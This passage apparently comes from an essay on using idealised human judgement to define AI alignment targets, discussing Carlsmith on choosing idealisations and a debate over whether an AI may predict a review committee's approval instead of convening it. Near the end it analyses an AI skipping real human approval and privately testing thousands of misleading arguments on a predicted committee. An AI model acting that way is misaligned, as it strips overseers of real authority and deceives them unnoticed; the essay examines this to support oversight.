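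A range of answers is less useful than a single one, but it more accurately reflects what the facts have settled. Its usefulness depends on which idealisations count as acceptable. If the set included a rater who thought that anyone on an antidepressant should stop immediately, A would no longer lose every comparison.

### Who chooses the idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that choosing among idealisations is itself a value judgement. He compares people with an imaginary robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into its program. We could give the robot more facts and check that its goal stayed the same, but we wouldn't need to idealise it to find out what it values, because we could read the program. People's values aren't written down anywhere. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a clear set of values.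 If the result of this process defines their values, we can't require the process to leave those values unchanged.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on them can regard the book as brainwashing, or as showing a truth they haven't yet seen. After reading it they would take the second view, but that doesn't show which view is right. "Full information" seems to include the book, so anyone who accepts that standard has in effect already decided to trust the book.

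We could look for the correct way to idealise a person's judgement in three places. The first is the world, but facts don't determine whether a person should decide in a calm mood or a passionate one, or how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition. The second is the person's own view of how to improve their judgement, but that view may be inconsistent or mistaken, and some people would choose a method that protected their present beliefs from any challenge. The third is the view they would have after idealisation, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. The idealised person's approval of the process isn't enough either, since a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

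Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, an informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors instead of happy puppies, and it can't explain why in terms he would understand. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about whether such a mind has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

Different methods might still lead to much the same values, which would make the choice between them less important, but nobody knows whether they would. Even without complete agreement, Carlsmith thinks it is fair to call some choices mistakes. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks. The argument therefore shows that people can't hand over all responsibility for the choice to an imagined expert, but not that every idealisation is equally good.

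Carlsmith still uses idealised selves as advisers. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere, see other people's lives clearly, and watch how different choices would turn out. He trusts this ghost a good deal, partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is, but trusts its distant successors less as they become harder to understand.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay agreed that idealisation fails as a definition of what is good but defended it as a guide. The reader argued that people can often identify conditions in which they would think better, such as freedom from immediate danger, and let the versions of themselves in those conditions choose the next improvement. Each version would approve the small step to the next. The reader conceded that even the first steps involve values, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, or between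 groups of people.

A developer can use idealised raters in the same limited way. Asking what a pharmacist would notice in answer A is a good way to find the missing warning. But the developer needs a reason beyond the pharmacist's greater knowledge to also let the pharmacist's preference decide between B and C.

### Does anyone actually have to approve?

If the standard is what people would approve of, an AI might be able to predict their verdict without asking. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues prompted a debate about this with a blog post on Jain and colleagues' research into combining human and AI judgement. They wrote that people would probably need to keep giving feedback because human values change, and that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about those values.

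A reader named Charlie disagreed, arguing that future AI systems will be able to predict how people behave in new situations and that people aren't reliable authorities on their own values.

Bridgers and colleagues explained that they meant an AI's action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even in the best conditions for judging. They did not mean that people always describe their values well. The best conditions might include experts from different cultures, time to deliberate, and AI help in spotting biases. In their example, people write a set of principles for an AI. The people answer and discuss questions, the AI drafts principles from their answers, and the people review the draft. The AI can point out where their criticisms conflict with what they said earlier.

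Charlie thought this plan was doomed because people's conclusions depend on what they read and how arguments are framed, so there is no single thing for those conclusions to be accurate about. Some people might also consider their snap judgements an important part of being human. Charlie wanted AI to learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, and an AI that could predict it accurately would not need it to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is also easier to manipulate than one the AI predicts as part of its own decision-making.

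Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. They agreed that people could be less involved once tests had shown this, but expected some checks to continue because values change and an AI might behave differently after training. They were also reluctant to let an AI assume it knows best and ignore people who disagree.

Charlie is right that a perfect prediction would give the same verdict as the meeting, but an imperfect one can fail badly when an AI uses it to search for proposals. Suppose a committee would approve 10 out of 1,000 proposals, and the AI predicts both approvals and rejections with 98% accuracy. The AI will predict approval for about 10 proposals the committee would approve and 20 it would reject, so two-thirds of its predicted approvals will be wrong. Asking the committee about those 30 would catch the wrong approvals and avoid 97% of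 the meetings needed to review every proposal.

A predicted committee may still be open to manipulation, even though nobody can bribe or threaten it. If the prediction is accurate, a misleading argument that would fool the real members will also fool the predicted ones, and the AI can try thousands of arguments on them without anyone noticing.

Part of the disagreement depends on what the committee is for. If its verdict is evidence about what people value, a good enough prediction of the verdict can replace it. But a prediction can't replace members who have authority, in Coyne's sense, because people who would have agreed to something have not yet agreed to it, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office.

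A developer can check a prediction of what an actual committee would decide by holding some of the meetings, but nobody can convene an idealised committee that knows every fact and has lived every life. A prediction of the idealised committee's verdict would have to rest on a theory of how to idealise people, and that theory might be wrong. The developer can much more easily test a prediction of what raters would conclude after a particular two-hour briefing, by giving some of them the briefing.
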